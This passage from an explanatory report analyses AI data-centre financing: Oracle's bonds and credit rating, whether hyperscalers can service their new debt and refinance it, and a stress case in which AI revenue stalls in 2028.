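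Neither total is a forecast of losses. Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value", and the Federal Reserve warns that it isn't directly comparable with debt. Like the $57 billion of rent in the Meta example, it adds up future payments without discounting them. It also includes guarantees that may never cost anything and "take-or-pay" contracts, which require a company to pay for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't use it. In EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Barr mentions energy contracts and data-centre leases. These are much more certain to cost money, but the companies will receive electricity and buildings in return.

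The totals still show how much of the future spending the companies can no longer easily cancel, but they are less useful for showing who would lose money if customers failed to pay. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Large cloud companies and chip makers have invested in AI developers and cloud start-ups that are also their customers, and Barr puts this circular financing at more than $100 billion.

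Purchase commitments also overlap with the capex forecasts. Alphabet's $924 billion in commitments equals more than four and a half years of capex at its 2026 rate. Alphabet will record servers bought under these contracts as capex when they are delivered, so much of the $924 billion is probably already in analysts' forecasts for 2027 to 2030. Adding the Bank of England's $4 trillion to those forecasts would count many servers twice.

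## Whether the new debt can be serviced

Servicing a debt means paying the interest on time and repaying the principal when it falls due. An ordinary Amazon bond is a claim on the whole company, so Amazon can pay its lenders with money from online shopping or advertising. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can likewise use money from their other businesses, so comparing the four companies' debt with XTB's figure of $80–150 billion for AI revenue doesn't show whether they can service it.

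AI revenue is a better test for borrowers with little other income. Specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave do little except rent out AI servers. A company set up to own one data centre can pay its lenders only from that building's rent and any guarantee attached to it. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from AI, and OpenAI also needs investors' money to pay its bills. Oracle is in between, because it has an older software business but is spending heavily on data centres for OpenAI.

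### Interest on the new bonds

Forecasts of bond sales in 2026 range from the Bank of England's $305 billion for hyperscalers to S&P Global's $400 billion, which includes related companies such as Nvidia. At a 5% rate, interest on those bonds would be $15–20 billion a year. At a 60% margin before depreciation, XTB's range for AI revenue would leave $48–90 billion, so AI revenue alone could cover at least twice the interest.

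The 5% is an assumption, and Oracle's bond sale in November shows what a weaker borrower pays. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) gives the coupon, or fixed yearly interest rate, on each bond.

| Oracle bonds, November 2026 | Amount, $ billion | Coupon | Interest, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due 2029 | 2.00 | 7.000% | 140 |
| Due 2031 | 1.75 | 7.450% | 130 |
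| Due 2033 | 2.25 | 7.850% | 177 |
| Due 2037 | 2.50 | 8.000% | 200 |
| Due 2046 | 1.50 | 8.650% | 130 |
| **Total** | **10.00** | **7.8% on average** | **777** |

Stronger companies pay less. In the same sale, Oracle first offered its longest bond at about 3.6 percentage points above US government bonds, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026). The bond's coupon was 8.65%, which implies the government was paying about 5% to borrow for 20 years. Investment-grade bonds yielded on average just under 0.8 points more than government bonds in late November, according to Brill, so a typical investment-grade company would have paid roughly 5.8%.

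| Yearly interest, $ billion | On $305 billion | On $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| At 5% | 15 | 20 |
| At 5.8%, a typical investment-grade rate | 18 | 23 |
| At 7.8%, Oracle's average | 24 | 31 |

Even the highest of these figures is well below $48 billion. But the equipment bought in 2026 will also lose about $96 billion of value a year if servers last six years. Adding interest at 5% brings the yearly cost to $111–116 billion, more than XTB's revenue range can cover. The $147–169 billion that customers will probably pay for AI in 2026 would leave $88–101 billion at the same margin, which is still too little.

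Lenders need less than that, because bonds paid for about half of the equipment or less. Repaying $305–400 billion in equal parts over six years, with 5% interest, would take $66–87 billion in the first year. Hyperscalers' own AI sales were running at roughly $82–87 billion a year in the autumn, which leaves about $50 billion a year at a 60% margin. That alone would comfortably cover the interest but wouldn't repay the bonds before the servers wore out.

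### What the whole companies earn

The lenders' case rests on hyperscalers' businesses other than AI. Brill calculates that hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA has grown by $323 billion. At 5.8%, interest on the new debt costs about $21 billion a year, which the increase in EBITDA could cover 15 times over.

That increase is before depreciation, which is about $148 billion a year for the equipment they bought in 2025 and 2026, under the same assumptions about useful life. Subtracting depreciation still leaves $175 billion, about eight times the interest.

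Brill gives the growth in EBITDA but not its level, so I use cash from operations as a rough substitute. In the year to September 2026, the four largest companies' cash from operations exceeded their spending on property and equipment by about $62 billion. Their quarterly capex suggests that spending was roughly $600 billion, so their cash from operations was about $660 billion. FactSet estimates the five hyperscalers' debt at about $700 billion, only slightly more. At 5.8%, interest on all of that debt would be $41 billion a year, or 6% of the four companies' cash from operations.

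Brill expects a cash shortfall of about $200 billion in 2027 and a recovery by 2029, so the comparison will get worse before it improves. If the shortfall in 2028 were $100 billion, the companies would have to raise another $300 billion over the two years, which would add about $17 billion of interest if they borrowed all of it. They could afford that even if their earnings stopped growing. Brill also cites a forecast that EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, but that growth matters more for leverage, the ratio of debt to EBITDA, than for paying the interest.

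*AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports a similar forecast from S&P, which expects negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it covers (the usual five and SpaceX), with no recovery until 2029. Microsoft, one of the six, told investors it expected its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027. S&P may be counting leases that Microsoft leaves out.

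S&P's models generally assume that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow in 2028. Brill's forecast depends on the same changes happening at about the same time, so the agreement between the two is less reassuring than it looks. If the changes came two years late and the companies borrowed $200 billion in each extra year, they would owe $400 billion more and pay about $23 billion more in interest. They could still service the debt, but their credit ratings would probably fall.

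In July, Moody's said hyperscalers' balance sheets were among the strongest of any companies and saw no imminent risk to their investment-grade ratings, according to Ma. Moody's earns fees from companies whose bonds it rates. Brill's firm may already hold these bonds, and it is keeping money in reserve to buy more if they get cheaper, so it could also gain from a fall in price. The interest calculation leads to the same conclusion using FactSet's debt figure and the companies' own cash flows, so it doesn't depend on trusting Moody's or Brill.

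The group average covers a very wide range. Quirke (2026), in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*, compares the July credit ratings of four of the companies. "Junk" means any rating below investment grade, and a notch is one step on the rating scale.

| Company | Rating | Notches above junk |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 10 |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 9 |
| Amazon | AA | 8 |
| Oracle | BBB− | 1 |

### Oracle's credit

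S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB− on 9 July. It admitted underestimating how much Oracle would need to invest, and nearly doubled its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for the year to May 2027, to about $42 billion. Its other concerns were an uncertain path to profit, fast-changing competition and dependence on a few customers, according to 财新网's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026).

OpenAI is Oracle's most important customer. S&P estimates that it accounts for around half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog. Oracle has made long-term commitments for buildings and equipment to serve OpenAI, and Quirke points out that Oracle would still have to pay for them in full if OpenAI paid late or stopped paying.

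Oracle is a little further from losing its investment-grade status than S&P's rating suggests. Fitch rates it BBB and Moody's rates it Baa2, an equivalent grade, both one notch above S&P's rating. Many bond indices use the middle of the three ratings, so a cut by S&P alone would not remove Oracle's bonds from an investment-grade index. But on 2 November Moody's kept a negative outlook on Oracle, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). A negative outlook means a downgrade is more likely than an upgrade, so Moody's general reassurance about hyperscalers applies least to Oracle.

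S&P gave Oracle a stable outlook when it cut the company's rating, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) accepts that agencies can give a company time to prove its business model, but argues that the numbers must also make sense. A stable outlook for a company with a $42 billion deficit is defensible only if the deficit shrinks soon, so S&P's case probably depends on its assumption about 2028.

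Bond investors were less patient, and were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk in July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. The 3.6-point spread Oracle offered in November was more than four times the investment-grade average. Part of the difference reflects the bond's 20-year life, since investors usually want a wider spread on longer bonds. It was also a first offer, which companies often narrow once orders arrive. But these two reasons don't explain most of the gap.

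#### Can Oracle stop borrowing?

Oracle responded by limiting its borrowing. On 28 October it promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money from investors, excluding refinancing, for its investment programme through fiscal 2030. It raised the full amount within a week by selling $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of bonds. It had already sold $20 billion of shares in its first fiscal quarter, so only a quarter of the $40 billion it has raised this fiscal year is debt, compared with the half or so it had planned.

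This is good for Oracle's lenders and bad for its shareholders, especially since Oracle sold the November shares at $116 each, 11% below the last closing price before the sale.

The $40 billion nearly matches the deficit S&P expected for this fiscal year, but Oracle has three more years of its programme to pay for. It expects help from vendor financing, hardware that customers supply themselves, and advance payments. With vendor financing, the supplier lends Oracle the money to buy its products, so Oracle still has to repay it. The other two would reduce Oracle's risk because the customer would pay for the equipment, but they depend on customers such as OpenAI having the cash.

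Interest is a small part of Oracle's problem. Interest on the new bonds is $777 million a year, less than 2% of the deficit S&P forecasts. Oracle mainly needs enough money to finish the data centres, and customers who can pay for them afterwards.

### Refinancing, and bonds that outlive servers

When a bond falls due, companies usually repay it by selling a new one, which is called refinancing. The risk is that lenders will want a much higher rate by then, or won't lend at all.

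Suppose Larch Hosting's $50 million bond falls due after one year. If lenders charge 9% instead of 6% to refinance it, Larch's annual interest rises from $3 million to $4.5 million, which it can easily afford. If nobody will lend, Larch has to repay the whole $50 million from its own cash. It has $9 million left from the first year and can generate another $49 million in the second if it buys no servers, which would leave $8 million after repaying the bond. But that works only if its customers keep paying, and lenders are most likely to refuse when customers are leaving.

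Higher interest rates would be expensive but affordable for hyperscalers as a group. An increase of one percentage point would add $7 billion a year to the interest on $700 billion of debt, but only once they had refinanced every bond. Refinancing is riskier for specialist clouds and single-project borrowers, which have less spare cash.

In 2026, government bond yields in several advanced economies reached their highest levels in nearly two decades, according to the Bank of England. The Bank suspects that demand for capital from AI investment is helping to push up interest rates around the world. If so, the companies' AI spending is making their own debt more expensive. They are also competing for lenders with the US government, whose deficit Ma puts at nearly $2 trillion for the fiscal year, and the Federal Reserve is no longer a big buyer of Treasury bonds.

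A long bond postpones refinancing, but it can outlast the equipment it pays for. Servers that Oracle buys in 2026 will be fully depreciated in 2032 if they last six years, and $6.25 billion of the $10 billion it borrowed in November falls due after that. The 20-year bond will cost $2.6 billion in interest on $1.5 billion of principal, and Oracle will have to replace its servers about three times before repaying it. The bondholders are therefore relying on Oracle to be profitable in the 2040s.

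The long maturity helps Oracle because the company cannot be forced to repay during a slump. The lender takes the risk instead, and Brill reports that lenders have started to resist. They increasingly want finished buildings instead of construction sites, stronger leases, more collateral and faster amortisation, which means repaying more of the principal each year. On a $60 million loan for six-year servers, a borrower that repays $10 million a year owes less as the servers age, whereas one that repays everything at the end still owes $60 million when the servers are worth almost nothing.

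### How worried are investors?

By July, S&P saw signs of fatigue in the bond market. Hyperscalers were paying a higher premium over risk-free bonds than before, and S&P wrote that "market participants are growing leery of quickly rising leverage". Morgan Stanley gave a similar warning that month in The Corner's *Record corporate debt issuance of $1.4 trillion so far this year* (2026). It wrote that demand for corporate bonds was still very strong, but the balance with supply was "increasingly fragile" and spreads could gradually widen.

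The five hyperscalers issued 11% of American investment-grade bonds sold in the first seven months of 2026, up from 2% in 2024, according to Vanguard data in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. A fund that caps its lending to any one company may have to turn down good bonds once it reaches the cap.

So far the fatigue has not spread to the whole market. According to Yicai's Chinese summary, the Federal Reserve's November report found that investment-grade spreads had changed little since its previous report and junk spreads had widened slightly. EconoTimes reports that the Bank of England found wider spreads among lower-rated borrowers with links to AI. Lenders seem to be charging the weaker AI borrowers more while still lending cheaply to most large companies.

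#### Zandi's forecast

Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, is more pessimistic about returns than his company's rating analysts are about debt. He expects AI to bring in $660 billion of revenue in 2030 but to need nearly $780 billion to cover its costs and satisfy investors, according to *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026). Investors would then earn only about 4% on their capital, less than the roughly 5% that Oracle's bond sale implies they could get by lending to the US government for 20 years.

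Zandi's figures also imply that shareholders would bear the loss. He puts the after-tax shortfall at about 12% of all the capital invested in AI and 18% of the equity, which implies that shareholders provided about two-thirds of the capital and lenders the rest. Since shareholders lose their money first, the shortfall would have to be more than five times as large to reach the average lender. This is why Zandi can expect AI share prices to fall while Moody's sees no imminent threat to hyperscalers' ratings.

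The average is less reassuring for lenders to a project with little equity. The shortfall could also be much larger than Zandi expects. His $780 billion is less than half of the $1.7 trillion needed in 2030 under Tunguz's assumptions if companies spend as much as analysts forecast. If the $1.7 trillion figure is more accurate and revenue is still only $660 billion, lenders to companies that depend on AI would probably lose money too.

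#### What the central banks fear

In September and October the Federal Reserve asked 23 people at banks, investment funds and other financial firms about the main risks to the financial system. About 20 of them (87%) named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the May survey, according to Lichtenberg. Their answers covered high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as complicated financing. The survey shows that worry about AI has risen sharply, but it doesn't measure how many respondents expect borrowers to default.

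The central banks are more concerned about how losses could spread. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr warned that hidden risks can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who can't tell which funds hold bad data-centre loans may sell all the funds. The Bank of England also thinks AI financing is making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. Both were describing a weakness in the system, though. The Bank of England also found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

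### If AI revenue stalled in 2028

A stress case shows how much trouble the five hyperscalers could absorb. Analysts expect them to spend about $1.08 trillion on capex in 2027, so Brill's forecast of free cash flow for that year implies $880 billion of cash from operations.

If AI revenue stopped growing in 2028 and investors stopped funding AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic might be unable to pay their computing suppliers. OpenAI was paying Microsoft at a rate of $40 billion a year in late 2026, and Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers average about $60 billion a year. If both stopped paying entirely, and the big tech companies could not find other customers for the servers or reduce their running costs, the big tech companies' cash from operations would fall by about $100 billion a year.

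The companies would still have to pay for their leases, even on buildings they no longer needed. FactSet counts $820 billion of leases that have not yet begun, which would cost about $55 billion a year if spread over 15 years. Cash from operations would then be $725 billion.

| Five hyperscalers, $ billion a year | 2027 | AI stalls, same capex | AI stalls, capex halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 880 | 725 | 725 |
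| Capex | −1,080 | −1,080 | −540 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−200** | **−355** | **+185** |

Suppose the companies owe $1 trillion by then and $100 billion of it falls due each year. If they kept building, they would have to raise $455 billion in one year, twice what they raised from bonds in 2026 up to late November. Investors would probably refuse to lend that much during a slump, at least at a reasonable rate. If the companies halved their capex, they could repay the $100 billion without new borrowing and have $85 billion left.

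The companies may be unable to cut that fast, because they have already promised to buy many of the chips and servers. If they cut capex by only a quarter, to $810 billion, free cash flow would be negative $85 billion. They would need $185 billion to cover that shortfall and repay maturing bonds, which is less than the $229 billion of bonds they sold in 2026.

This case assumes that two of the largest AI customers stop paying everything at once, which is unlikely. It also assumes that advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services are unaffected, though a collapse in AI spending could cause a recession that hurts all three. If those businesses lost another $200 billion of cash from operations, the companies would have to cut capex by about 60% to repay their bonds without borrowing. Even then, capex would be higher than it was in 2025.

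### Who would be hurt first

If investors stopped funding AI developers, the developers would be hurt first, followed by the specialist clouds that rent servers to them. The more a cloud company had borrowed, the less its rents would have to fall before it lost money.

A gigawatt of capacity costs about $42 billion to build, according to Goldman Sachs's figures. Apollo, which Pringle quotes, puts the yearly cost of that capacity at about $7 billion, including depreciation. If the owner borrowed 80% of the construction cost at Oracle's average interest rate, interest would add $2.6 billion a year, for a total of $9.6 billion. Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out the chips brings in $22.9 billion a year, so rents could fall by 58% before the owner made a loss. But H100 rents fell by more than that, almost four-fifths, between the summer of 2023 and October 2025. A specialist cloud would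 also probably pay a higher interest rate than Oracle.

The risk to lenders who financed a single data centre would depend on the tenant. If Meta had leased the building, it would keep paying rent out of its advertising revenue, which would strain its cash flow but protect the lenders until the lease ended. If the tenant were an AI developer that had run out of money, the lenders, which include life insurers and junk-bond funds, would be left with an empty building when many other data centres were also empty.

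Oracle would be in trouble sooner than the other hyperscalers. It could order fewer servers but could not easily get out of its leases, and half of its expected revenue would be in doubt. A downgrade to junk would then make refinancing harder when it needed the money.

A capex cut that protected hyperscalers' lenders would hurt suppliers most. Larch could repay its bond once it stopped buying servers, but its server maker lost a $90 million sale. In the stress case, halving capex costs suppliers $540 billion a year in sales. If 65% of that would have gone on servers and networking equipment, their makers would lose about $350 billion a year, not far below the $375 billion in yearly sales that Cahn's estimate implies for Nvidia's data-centre business. Construction firms and makers of power and cooling equipment would lose the remaining $190 billion.

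Chip makers could face losses on their customers' debt as well as lower sales. The Federal Reserve found that GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of chips that smaller companies use as loan collateral. If a specialist cloud company defaulted and its chips sold cheaply, the chip maker would have to pay out while its sales were falling. Its stakes in such customers would also lose value, and it would have less money to invest in the AI developers and cloud companies that still needed funding.
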